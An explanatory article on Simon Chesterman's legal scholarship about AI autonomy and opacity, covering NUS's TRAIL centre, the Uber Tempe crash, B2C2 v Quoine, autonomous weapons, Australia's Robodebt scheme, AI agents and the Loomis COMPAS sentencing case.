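# Simon Chesterman and NUS TRAIL on AI autonomy, opacity and explanation in law

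## Simon Chesterman, the TRAIL centre and the two articles

Simon Chesterman is a professor of law at the National University of Singapore (NUS) who writes on international law, public authority and the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI). Two of his articles examine what happens to legal accountability when machines make decisions that people used to make. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Autonomy* (2019), he asks which decisions people may hand over to a machine, and with what safeguards. In *Through a Glass, Darkly* (2020), he considers decisions that cannot be explained, sometimes even by the people who built the system. His examples come from roads, battlefields, welfare offices and criminal courts. He approaches them mostly as a public lawyer, asking who holds power over whom and who must answer for its use.

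### Chesterman's earlier work

Before turning to AI, he wrote about war and espionage. After studying in Melbourne and Oxford, he worked for the United Nations' humanitarian office in Yugoslavia and for two conflict-research organisations in New York. From 2006 to 2011 he ran New York University's law programme in Singapore. His first books concerned states that turn on their own people or collapse. *Just War or Just Peace?* (2001) covers humanitarian intervention, and *You, the People* (2004) covers territories under UN administration. He then wrote about private actors who do the state's work. With Chia Lehnardt he edited *From Mercenaries to Market* (2007), about private military companies, and with Angelina Fisher he edited *Private Security, Public Order* (2009), about the outsourcing of public services and its limits. A 2008 article dealt with American intelligence agencies' use of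 contractors, and *One Nation Under Surveillance* (2011) dealt with the powers that intelligence agencies claimed in response to terrorism.

In the introduction to *We, the Robots?*, his later book on AI, Chesterman presents the project as building on this work. A government that pays a company to gather intelligence or lets software settle a benefits claim has moved a public power outside the chain of officials who answer for it. Chesterman makes the comparison himself in the autonomy article, where he writes that three decades of attempts to regulate mercenaries suggest that some functions are "inherently governmental" and that a state may not transfer them to contractors, machines or anyone else. The analogy is limited because a court can fine or imprison a contractor but not a program. Chesterman also argues in the book against giving AI systems legal personality, so in his view responsibility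 has to fall on a person, a company or the state.

Chesterman was Dean of NUS Law from 2012 to 2022, and both articles and the book appeared during that time. His current NUS Law profile, *Simon Chesterman*, lists him as David Marshall Professor of Law, Vice Provost for educational innovation, founding Dean of NUS College (an undergraduate college of the university), and AI Governance and Policy Lead at the NUS AI Institute. He has kept writing on the subject, most recently in "Silicon Sovereigns", a 2026 article on AI, international law and the technology industry.

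### TRAIL

NUS Law launched its Centre for Technology, Robotics, Artificial Intelligence & the Law, or TRAIL, on 5 December 2019. NUS (2019) described it as an aspiring international think-tank where lawyers and non-lawyers would study the legal, ethical and policy questions raised by information technology, AI, data analytics and robotics. Daniel Seng, an associate professor of law, became the first director, with David Tan from the law faculty and Chang Ee-Chien from the School of Computing as his deputies. Seng also wanted the centre to use data analytics and language processing to understand legal problems better.

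The centre had held its first seminar that August, before the formal launch, on a topic close to Chesterman's. George Williams, then dean of law at the University of New South Wales, spoke on the rule of law and the automation of government decisions. TRAIL's brochure *Artificial Intelligence & Technology* (2020) records that the participants discussed legal safeguards for technology that helps judges with sentencing and bail, and for its use in detention without trial and in calculating tax. Williams had co-written an article with nearly the same title as his talk, and Chesterman cites it in both of his own articles.

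Tan is now Co-Director. In late 2026, TRAIL's website featured a two-day conference on AI governance and liability, with sessions on what remedy people should have when an AI-enabled product or service harms them. A TRAIL seminar on 16 September 2025, "Presumption vs. Reality: Unpacking Legal Trust in AI Systems", was more closely related to the problem of explanation.

TRAIL's 2020 brochure names Chesterman as one of twelve academic fellows. He was also dean of the faculty that houses the centre, but he did not direct it or sit on its executive committee. The brochure lists his project "Regulating Artificial Intelligence: Algorithms, Robots and the Limits of the Law", a title very close to the subtitle of his book. The centre's first annual report, *Year in Review 2020*, credits him with a paper in a *Singapore Academy of Law Journal* special issue that Seng edited and the centre counted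 as its first flagship project. Neither document lists the autonomy article or the opacity article, and Chesterman had put the autonomy article online eleven weeks before the centre's launch. There is therefore no good ground for calling either article a TRAIL project.

### From working papers to a book

Both articles began in NUS Law's working paper series. Chesterman posted the autonomy paper on 16 September 2019 and revised it the following April. The *Notre Dame Journal on Emerging Technologies* published it in its first volume, in 2020. The opacity paper went online in April 2020 and came out in the *American Journal of Comparative Law* in 2021. He also condensed it into a post, *AI's "Black Box" Problem*, for the American Society of Comparative Law.

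Cambridge University Press published *We, the Robots?* in 2021. The first part of the book has a chapter on each of three challenges to regulation: speed, autonomy and opacity. The second part covers existing legal tools (responsibility, personality, transparency), and the third considers new rules, new institutions and the possible use of AI as a regulator. In the acknowledgements, Chesterman lists both articles among the material he built on. By then he was arguing more broadly that regulation, which he takes to mean public control of an activity, needs states. But no state can regulate AI alone, and the two with the most influence over it, China and the United States, are among the wariest of international rules that would bind them. A reviewer in the *Singapore Journal of Legal Studies* (*We the Robots?*, 2022) welcomed the book as the first distinctively Singaporean voice in debates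 that North Americans, Europeans and Australians had dominated.

In the abstract of the opacity paper, Chesterman wrote of deep learning methods (machine learning with many-layered networks) that are "impossible to explain in a manner that humans can comprehend". In the book, Chesterman changed this to "difficult or impossible" and referred to "some" techniques. The later wording is a safer basis for a legal rule because it can remain true after a good deal of scientific progress, even if researchers explain one of the supposedly inexplicable systems.

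### Written rules, learned rules and the human in the loop

Both articles cover only narrow AI, by which Chesterman means systems that apply cognitive functions to particular tasks a human would typically do, such as driving a car or assessing a loan. He leaves aside general AI, a system that could perform any intellectual task a person can. He thinks narrow systems raise the more immediate questions, though he does not dismiss the worry that a general system might put its own priorities above ours.

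Much depends on where a system's rules come from. In older kinds of program, people write them, as with a supermarket checkout that adds up prices or a benefits program that checks an applicant's details against fixed conditions. Chesterman compares this to deduction and would not normally call the result autonomous, because the outcome can be traced to a human author. The same is true of a decision tree in the simple sense, where someone has set the questions and the outcome of each branch in advance. Such a tree can grow very large, but a patient reader can still follow it from top to bottom.

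Machine learning is closer to induction. The computer improves at a task without specific programming for it, by drawing inferences from past data or by trial and error against some measure of success. In a spam filter, for example, one algorithm sorts the mail, people flag its mistakes, and a second algorithm uses those mistakes to make the first more accurate. Nobody has to write down what spam looks like. Google's AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules of the board game Go and mastered the game within three days. It then won a hundred games to nil against the earlier version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The makers of that earlier version could not explain how it had arrived at its strategies.

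In *B2C2 v Quoine* (2019), a Singapore court had to consider the nature of a trading program. A fault in Quoine's software had led it to carry out seven cryptocurrency trades, worth about $12 million, at 250 times the going rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2, the other party to them, sued. Under the common law, a mistake by one party can void a contract if the other party knew of it, so the judge had to decide whose knowledge counted when B2C2's program traded. He held that it was the programmer's, because the program was deterministic and did only what it had been programmed to do. The programmer could not have foreseen Quoine's later fault, so Quoine lost. Chesterman notes that the judge kept to the facts before him and left room for the law to develop if a computer could one day be said to have a mind of its own.

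Seng disagreed with part of this reasoning in a commentary written at the Singapore Supreme Court's request after the 2020 appeal. According to TRAIL's summary, he thought that whether the algorithm was deterministic was largely irrelevant to the question of mistake. The trades had gone through at a wildly wrong price, and price is a material term of a contract. If he is right, the distinction between written and learned rules matters less to contract law than the trial judgment suggests, though it may still matter a great deal when a citizen wants reasons for an official decision.

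Human involvement in a system's decisions is usually described in terms of a loop, meaning the process that leads to a decision. With a human *in* the loop, the system makes a recommendation and a person decides, as when a bank officer sees a suggested interest rate and then sets one. With a human *over* the loop, the system acts while a person watches and can step in. With the human *out* of the loop, the process runs with little or no human involvement. A bank could use the same software in all three ways, so the terms describe an arrangement of staff and procedures as much as a type of machine.

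They can also make the arrangement look better than it is. A bank officer who accepts the suggested rate hundreds of times a week is only nominally in the loop. In the opacity article, Chesterman draws on work by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey to distinguish two human weaknesses. Complacency is a lapse of attention. People who have let go of a steering wheel cannot stay alert for long in case they need to grab it again, and several carmakers have decided to skip the level of automation that would require this. Automation bias is a tendency to trust the system's analysis more than one's own, and it can affect even an attentive person.

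In a survey of Canadian lawyers and judges, many preferred risk-scoring software to subjective judgment, although they did not think it especially good at predicting behaviour. One attraction was that using it made them less likely to be blamed if a decision turned out badly. This is a fairly rational response to how institutions assign blame, rather than inattention or misplaced trust, so warning people about the software's limits would probably do little to change it.

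Chesterman does not try to cure any of this, which he says would go far beyond his subject. He insists only that complacency and bias should not let anyone escape accountability, by which he means only the duty to give an account of a decision, if need be after the fact. He treats responsibility for the harm a decision causes as a separate matter, though he does not want people to escape that either. Courts are the model for the duty to give an account. Judges give reasons, lower courts are bound only by the legal basis of the ruling, and appeal courts search the reasons for errors. Failure to give reasons can itself be a ground of appeal. Juries are an exception because they need not explain their verdicts, so even the law allows some unexplained decisions, as long as their scope is limited.

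### How the two problems differ

Chesterman keeps "autonomous" for a system that takes decisions without further input from a human. A car with cruise control is only automated, because the driver stays in charge while the car holds its speed. He is wary of the word's history. The Greeks used it for cities that made their own laws, and Kant used it for rational beings who legislate the moral law for themselves. Today people often use it to mean living according to one's own desires and values, but AI systems, he writes, have no desires or values in any meaningful sense. He therefore sees the problem as people's transfer of some of their authority to decide, and asks whether they should have transferred it, how, and under what safeguards. Autonomy is difficult for lawyers because legal rules mostly presuppose a human being who acts and whom others can hold to account.

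Opacity is the quality of being difficult to understand or explain, whether because of trade secrecy, complexity or the method itself. Chesterman calls it "a challenge to our ability to understand and evaluate actions". It can arise even when a human makes the decision. If a judge reads a secret risk score before passing sentence, the defendant cannot find out how the score was produced. Conversely, investigators may be able to reconstruct from a driverless car's records what its software detected in the seconds before a crash, yet find no driver to whom the traffic laws apply.

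Many systems raise both problems at once, and Chesterman did not fully separate them at first. He headed the last part of the autonomy article "Black Box Decision-Making and Legitimacy", although a black box is a matter of opacity, and changed the heading to "Algorithmic Decision-Making and Legitimacy" in *We, the Robots?* He put the European debate about a right to explanation outside the scope of the autonomy article. In that article he divides the problem of autonomy into three parts and illustrates each with a different field of machine decisions. He also divides the problem of opacity into three, according to what can go wrong when nobody can examine how a decision was made.

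## The Tempe crash, autonomous weapons and Robodebt: three problems of autonomy

In Chesterman's article, driverless cars raise the practical problem of managing risk, and autonomous weapons raise the moral question of whether a machine should make certain decisions at all. Software that decides people's debts and benefits raises a problem of legitimacy, because a public authority has handed its power to an algorithm. Chesterman starts with the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona.

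### The crash on Mill Avenue

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's driving system, and it carried a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who was supposed to take over if something went wrong.

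Chesterman relied on preliminary findings from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not assign legal fault. According to those findings, the system calculated 1.3 seconds before impact that it needed to brake hard, but Uber had disabled emergency braking to avoid erratic behaviour. Two months after he posted his paper, the NTSB's fuller report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), corrected the figure to 1.2 seconds and showed that the problem had begun earlier.

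The sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then switched between the two several times before classifying her as a bicycle for a while. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it treated her as standing still or travelling along the next lane. Uber's engineers had not planned for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times and its safety drivers reported that they occasionally met such people.

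When the system finally placed her in the car's path, it delayed braking for one second. The engineers had built in this delay because they worried about false alarms, and it gave the safety driver time to take over. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent a collision. By then it could not, so 0.2 seconds before impact the car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. It hit her at 39 mph. Uber had also switched off Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to avoid radar interference. In a later track test, a standard car of the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

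Vasquez was streaming a video on her phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes or so, and looked up about a second before impact. The investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting. They gave her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing one. Five months before the crash, the company had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. It filmed its drivers, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings.

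Engineers grade driving automation on a six-level scale published by SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Drives |
| 1 | Assists, for example by holding the speed | Drives, hands on the wheel |
| 2 | Steers, accelerates and brakes | Watches the road, ready to take over at any moment |
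| 3 | Drives and watches the road | May look away, but must respond to a request to take over |
| 4 | Drives, and can stop safely if nobody takes over | Need not respond |
| 5 | Drives in all conditions | Nothing |

For lawyers, the important step is from level two to level three, where the system takes over watching the road. Chesterman described the Uber car as level two in theory, with a driver who behaved as though it were level three. The NTSB thought Uber was aiming for level four. Both descriptions make sense, because Uber was trying to build a car that needed no driver but, until it succeeded, relied on a driver to watch the road constantly. People are bad at this kind of monitoring, and according to research the NTSB reviewed, they are worse at noticing an automated system's failures when those failures are rare. A standby driver therefore becomes less dependable as the car improves.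 This means that a law requiring a person behind the wheel may do little to prevent crashes, even though it reliably provides someone to blame for them.

### Who pays and who is punished

Chesterman expects civil law to adapt without much trouble. An injured person can sue a careless driver for negligence or a manufacturer for a defective product, and compulsory insurance covers many of the remaining losses. As the system does more of the driving, the driver's duty of care shrinks and more claims go to the manufacturer. The manufacturer pays more for insurance and charges more for its cars, so drivers still bear the cost. A crash caused by a hacker is similar to one caused by a stranger who cuts the brake cables.

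In the United States, someone who sues over a car's design has to show that a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced the risk. Chesterman concedes that this test has caused difficulty with new technology. The test might not have been hard to meet in Tempe, since the alternative was already in the car and Uber had turned it off. No court decided the point, because Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks.

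Chesterman is less confident about criminal law. Most traffic offences apply to a human driver, so when a car has none, prosecutors may have nobody to charge, or may charge a blameless passenger. Among American states, Texas treats the owner of the driving system as the operator under traffic law, while Georgia treats whoever causes the car to move as the operator. Tennessee went furthest and defined the driving system itself as the "driver", though Chesterman found no sign that anyone had relied on this to impose a penalty. He suggests that regulators could treat most violations as faults to correct, by ordering improvements or withdrawing a system's authorisation. Ordinary punishment would be kept for people and companies whose conduct amounts to a crime.

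The prosecutor who reviewed the Tempe case found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part, as Fortune (2019) reported, but wanted police to investigate Vasquez further. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge gave her three years' supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

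The driver was convicted, but the people who had left her alone in the car, neglected the recordings and switched off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking were not. Her case is a better argument for reform than the case lawyers usually imagine, in which the car is empty, because it shows that driver-centred law can go wrong even when there is a driver to convict. In 2026, the NTSB was investigating a Waymo car that had hit a student, causing minor injuries. Waymo classes its system as level four, meaning it is designed not to rely on a person taking over in time.

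Britain has since gone some way towards the reform Chesterman wanted. He had welcomed the Law Commission's idea of a "user-in-charge", somewhere between a driver and a passenger, but thought it did not settle who would be responsible when something went wrong. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the user-in-charge is a person in an authorised vehicle who could take control but is not doing so while the automated feature is engaged. With some exceptions, that person commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle drives. Responsibility for its driving passes to an "authorised self-driving entity", as the law firm Shoosmiths explains in *Automated Vehicles Act*. The vehicle must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*.

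The immunity did not take effect when the Act passed. Maílis Carrilho's summary, updated in September 2026, gives 2027 as the government's target for implementing it. The immunity would probably not have helped Vasquez, because she was testing an unfinished system and her job was to watch it.

### Quoine on appeal

For private law, Chesterman relies on *B2C2 v Quoine*, in which the trial judge looked to the programmer's knowledge to decide what a trading program "knew". The Singapore Court of Appeal gave its judgment in February 2020, after he had posted his paper. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*, a majority of four judges upheld the finding that Quoine had broken its contract but reversed a separate finding of breach of trust.

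B2C2's programmer, Maxime Boonen, had given the software a fallback price of ten bitcoin for one unit of ether, another cryptocurrency. The software used this price when the exchange had too few orders for it to calculate a better one. The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. After Quoine's fault emptied the order book, Quoine's own system bought ether for two customers at roughly the fallback price.

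The majority considered what the programmer knew from when he wrote the program until the contract was made. Someone who discovers a mistake halfway through and leaves the program running to exploit it cannot rely on his earlier ignorance. The majority asked whether Boonen knew, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken trader would ever accept his price, and whether he was acting to take advantage of that. He had set the price mainly to protect his firm, not to exploit such a mistake. The majority also held that the customers' mistake was about how the platform would operate, rather than about a term of the contract. Seng's focus on price would make that distinction harder to draw.

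This reasoning depends on the program being deterministic, which the court took to mean that it always gives the same output for the same input and that it cannot develop its own responses. These two descriptions are equivalent for Boonen's software, but may not be for machine learning. After training, a system can give the same answer to the same input every time, even though no programmer chose that answer. Working backwards from the output would then lead to the training data, and perhaps not to anyone's intention.

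Jonathan Mance, who wrote separately, saw a wider role for equity, the part of the common law that tempers strict rules with fairness. He thought that where a party ought to have known of a mistake, a court could also consider whether it was unconscionable for that party to insist on keeping the benefit after discovering the mistake. That approach might suit machine-learning systems better, because a judge can assess what people did the next morning even if nobody can say what the program's decisions were based on.

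### Weapons, mercenaries and the missing human

The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Since the 1970s, navies have used guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles, with little controversy. Calls for a ban mostly concern weapons that would search for people to kill.

Chesterman thinks critics often rely on a weak argument for banning autonomous weapons when they say that a machine could not tell a fighter from a civilian or recognise that an enemy was surrendering. These are shortcomings of sensors and software, which engineers may overcome. A machine might even obey the laws of war better than a soldier, since many war crimes come from fatigue, fear or anger.

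Chesterman is right that an objection to poor performance weakens once the performance improves, but a commander has to decide about the weapon available now. He compares the difficulty for autonomous weapons to that of cars moving among pedestrians, and the Uber car failed to recognise one woman with a bicycle on a lit street where nobody was trying to deceive it. Poor performance may still rule out a particular weapon, because the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its member states to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law.

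Chesterman's deeper objection is that no human makes the decision. He argues that somebody should have to face the moral choice of whether to kill, and that others should be able to hold that person to account afterwards. A drone pilot may be thousands of miles from the battlefield but still chooses the target, whereas the operator of a fully autonomous weapon is psychologically absent as well. Chesterman quotes the International Committee of the Red Cross's view that a weapon beyond human control "would be unlawful by its very nature". He does not go quite that far, and he rejects the argument that general treaty language about humanity and public conscience already prohibits such weapons.

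Chesterman turns instead to the law on mercenaries. A 1989 treaty tried to ban them, but it defined a mercenary partly by the desire for private gain, which is very hard to prove, and few states signed. The Swiss government and the Red Cross later tried another approach with the Montreux Document, which government experts drafted in 2008 and which concentrates on the hiring state. That state keeps its obligations under international law whoever does the fighting, and there are some activities it may not outsource. This is the basis for Chesterman's claim that some functions are "inherently governmental".

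The comparison works well for the duties of states, which are the same whether a state sends a soldier, a contractor or a machine. It works less well for individual guilt. A mercenary can refuse an unlawful order, and a court can imprison him if he obeys it. A state that replaces him with a machine has one fewer person to put on trial. Li Qiang and Xie Dan, Chinese scholars whom Chesterman cites, propose holding the commander or official who chose to use a fully autonomous weapon criminally responsible for the violations that follow. A court would then have someone to try, but it may hesitate to convict a commander of a crime he neither intended nor foresaw.

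The comparison also leaves open which functions a state must keep. The Montreux Document's example is authority over a prisoner-of-war camp, which the Geneva Conventions had already reserved for an officer of the regular armed forces. No comparable treaty provision expressly reserves the choice of a target for a human being, so calling that choice "inherently governmental" assumes what opponents of autonomous weapons still have to show.

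When Chesterman wrote in 2019, a UN group of governmental experts was examining autonomous weapons and had endorsed legal reviews of new weapons as a possible guiding principle. A handful of states wanted a complete ban, but he thought a treaty without the leading military powers would be "posturing at best". He observed that states more capable of building these weapons tended to oppose them less.

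### Robodebt

From 2015, the Australian government used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to calculate and recover supposed overpayments of welfare. Chesterman cites it as a case of software consistently applying rules that were incomplete versions of complicated legislation. On the figures he had, about one in five people wrongly received a debt notice.

Robodebt took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year, even though benefits depended on income in each fortnight. Someone who had worked for six months and then claimed benefits for six could appear to have been earning all along, and had to produce old payslips to prove otherwise. In November 2019, the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way had no proper legal basis. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, called the scheme "crude and cruel"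 and found that government lawyers had raised doubts about its legality before it began.

The judge who approved a class-action settlement in 2021 recorded that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. That settlement included A$112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

Chesterman's description suggests that something was lost when people turned the legislation into code. The royal commission's account is more critical of officials, who chose to average incomes and instructed the software to do so. Robodebt is also an awkward example of autonomy, because people wrote its rules and Chesterman would not normally call such a program autonomous. Yet it fits his definition of taking decisions without further human input, since it replaced much of the checking that staff had done. The definition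 is useful here because it draws attention to the absence of an official rather than to how sophisticated the software was.

Chesterman allows private firms more freedom than public authorities to automate for efficiency. A company may choose to hire a man because his name is Jared, but his name should not affect whether he receives benefits. Citizens are entitled to expect proper process from a public authority as well as low cost. Chesterman also worries that an automated decision about someone's rights may treat that person purely as a means. In Robodebt, the government sought savings and left people on low incomes to find and prove its errors.

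Clerks who averaged incomes by hand would have wronged people in the same way, but automation let the government repeat the error on a huge scale with few staff in a position to notice. Chesterman thinks software may sometimes be preferable to careless or corrupt officials, and he accepts automation where people have a remedy. In some cases under the GDPR, that includes the right to bring a complaint to a human being.

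### Three kinds of reasoning

Chesterman matches each problem to a kind of argument. He thinks people judge cars as utilitarians do, by weighing benefits and drawbacks. Debates about weapons concern duties and absolute prohibitions, and debates about public decisions belong to political theory.

The three problems overlap in his own evidence. In an online experiment with millions of participants, people generally preferred a driverless car to spare the young over the old, but a German ethics commission wanted to prohibit distinctions by age, regardless of public preference. The commission's proposal is a rule of duty, though it appears in a discussion of road safety. On weapons, he says the minimum states might agree on is a ban on machines that nobody can call off, because the danger outweighs their military benefits. That reasoning is utilitarian. The complaint that Robodebt treated people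 as means comes from Kant's account of moral duty.

The scheme works better as a set of questions to ask about every case. The article's abstract presents three "discrete" challenges, but in *Autonomy*, the book chapter based on the article, Chesterman (2021) calls them three "lenses", a word he had used in the article's conclusion. Through all three, he asks whether people should transfer a decision to a machine, how, and with what safeguards. Most people would have accepted the testing of driverless cars in principle, and the failure in Tempe was in the safeguards. Opponents of autonomous weapons reject the transfer itself.

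### AI agents

Chesterman's article includes an early and rather silly example of software making purchases. Two Swiss artists gave a program called Random Darknet Shopper up to $100 a week in bitcoin to buy items at random from hidden online markets, and it bought a bag of ecstasy pills. Police seized the exhibition, but the prosecutor decided that the purchase was within the realm of art and brought no charges. Existing law was adequate here mainly because the prosecutor used common sense.

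Today's AI agents plan and carry out complex tasks with little supervision. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) compares them with human agents, such as brokers and employees. The law has long dealt with agents who know more than the people they act for, exercise discretion and may be disloyal. The usual remedies are good incentives, monitoring and enforcement of the rules. Kolt doubts that these will work well for software that acts at great speed and scale and makes decisions people cannot interpret. Uber could not keep an employee's attention on a single car, so it is hard to see how a person could usefully monitor thousands of transactions.

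Another difficulty is that a developer sued for negligence may say that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes making this defence harder when an agent injures someone. Courts would more readily accept that the developer owed a duty of care, using clear categories instead of a detailed inquiry into what the developer could foresee. They would still examine the facts closely when deciding whether the developer had been careless and whether the harm was too remote. The justification is that developers often choose accuracy and efficiency over predictability, and should answer for that choice. Chesterman attributes some opacity to deep learning itself, but adopting an opaque method is still the developer's choice.

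The proposal would help an injured person bring a claim, but somebody must also be able to pay it. Chesterman's optimism about cars depends heavily on compulsory insurance and on companies that are easy to identify. A person who runs an agent online generally needs neither a licence nor insurance, and the agent may deal with strangers who don't know who is behind it. *Quoine* offers some help with contracts, since the majority held traders to the bargains their programs made without a last look. But B2C2's software followed a strategy that Boonen had written, and he could explain in court why he had chosen its price. The user of an agent may be able to produce only the instruction they gave it.

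## The Loomis sentence: what is wrong with a decision nobody can explain

Chesterman opens his article on opacity with the case of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sent to prison in 2013. The judge cited risk scores from a computer program and, unlike B2C2's programmer, could not have explained how the program arrived at them.

### The score and the sentence

On a night in February 2013, someone in a car fired two shotgun rounds at a house in La Crosse, Wisconsin. Nobody was hurt. Police chased Loomis until he crashed into a snowdrift, and caught him after he ran. Prosecutors believed he had been driving during the shooting. He denied any part in it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The plea agreement allowed the judge to consider the dismissed shooting charges, and the judge did so because he did not believe Loomis's version.

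Before sentencing, the judge received a background report with scores from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). Northpointe (since renamed Equivant) designed this software to help prison and probation staff choose treatment and supervision. It compares a person's criminal file and interview answers with data about other offenders, and scores the risk of further crime from one to ten. It rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the background report warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone should go to prison. The prosecutor still used them to argue about the sentence.

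Judge Scott Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, and the risk assessment. He imposed two consecutive terms totalling six years in prison and five under supervision. In a short summary of his article, Chesterman writes that the judge ruled out probation because the algorithm predicted reoffending. This overstates the algorithm's role, since Horne gave other reasons and Loomis was already on probation for a drug offence when he was arrested.

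### The appeal

Loomis argued that the use of the score had denied him due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure, for three reasons. He could not check the score's accuracy, because Northpointe treated the formula as a trade secret. The score described groups of offenders, while he was entitled to a sentence based on his own case. It also took his sex into account.

The justices ruled against him unanimously. On accuracy, they pointed out that the report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, which he could have corrected, and that he and the judge had seen the same copy. Chesterman notes that the judge had no information Loomis lacked, because the judge did not know how the software had reached the score either. An expert witness had testified that a court could not tell whether COMPAS was comparing a defendant with people in Wisconsin, New York or California.

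Secrecy also weakened Loomis's argument about sex. He thought the program counted being male as a risk factor, while the state thought it only compared men with other men, and neither side could prove its view. The court held that taking sex into account made the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on it. The court thought a score based on group data might have been unlawful if it had decided the sentence, but was useful as one piece of information among several.

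The court then set limits. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and a score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can safely be supervised in the community. Judges must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report containing COMPAS scores must carry written cautions on five points:

- The company has kept the formula secret.
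- The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have asked whether the scores wrongly rate minority offenders as riskier.
- Nobody had yet checked the software against Wisconsin's own population, and such tools need constant monitoring.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

In Loomis's case, the court found that the score was "not determinative" and that Horne had given it "little or no weight". It relied on Horne's statement at a later hearing that he would have passed exactly the same sentence without it. That is hard to reconcile with what he said at sentencing, when he listed the risk assessment among his reasons for refusing probation. The cautions would not have helped much either. A judge who reads them learns that a score may be wrong, but not how to find out whether it is wrong about a particular defendant.

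Two justices agreed with the result but wrote separately. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack insisted that a judge may consider a score but may not rely on it, though it is very hard for anyone but the judge to check which happened. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She thought the court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers how the program worked and got few answers, yet they had refused, over her dissent, to accept a brief from Northpointe.

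Loomis then asked the US Supreme Court to hear his case, and in March 2017 the Court asked the federal government for its view. The government thought risk scores raised "novel constitutional questions" but advised the justices to wait for a better case. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Solicitor General files amicus brief regarding COMPAS in Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2017), the government's reasons included the narrow purposes for which Wisconsin had approved the software and the finding that the sentence would have been the same without the score. The Court declined to hear the case on 26 June 2017, which left the Wisconsin ruling in place without endorsing it. Loomis left prison in August 2019 after serving the full six years.

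### Secret, complicated or inexplicable

Chesterman thinks the right response to an opaque system depends on why it is opaque. If the owner keeps it secret (proprietary opacity), a court can order disclosure. If it is intricate but explainable in principle (complex opacity), a court can call experts. With deep learning, the method itself is opaque (natural opacity), and Chesterman sees three possible responses: developing new forms of explanation, accepting that nobody can explain some decisions, or keeping machines from making those decisions.

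No court ordered Northpointe to disclose its formula, so the remedy that Chesterman considers straightforward was never tried. Some courts have been stricter. In *People v Fortin* (2017), a California court excluded software results that a defendant had offered as evidence, partly because the software's developer would not share the formula with other scientists. Loomis could not count on similar protection, because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing in Wisconsin.

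COMPAS was secret and complicated, but it was not naturally opaque. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, stress that it is not a product of modern machine learning. According to Northpointe's documentation, the program groups the answers to 137 questions into a few scales, such as history of violence, multiplies each scale by a weight, and adds the results to two figures for age. The company withheld the weights. If the documentation is right, anyone with the full formula could calculate a score by hand.

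Rudin and colleagues looked at the lowest scores at each age in data from Florida. Under the software maker's documented formula, these should have formed a straight line, but they formed a curve. The researchers concluded that the software probably did not treat age as its maker described, though they could not confirm this without the company's data.

*Loomis* therefore gives only indirect support to Chesterman's claim about deep learning. He himself classes COMPAS as proprietary, and presents the dispute as a preview of what will happen with more complex systems. Under the court's reasoning, it is enough that a defendant can check the answers fed into the software and knows as much about it as the judge, so a deep-learning score would pass too. But the case cannot show that some systems are impossible to explain, because nobody made Northpointe explain COMPAS.

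Courts may not need inexplicable systems at all. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* for models that people can follow from the start, instead of black boxes with a second program added to explain them. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary, and one that does not match will sometimes mislead. Rudin has proposed that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects someone's life without proving that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) predicts that this rule would rarely, if ever, allow a black box.

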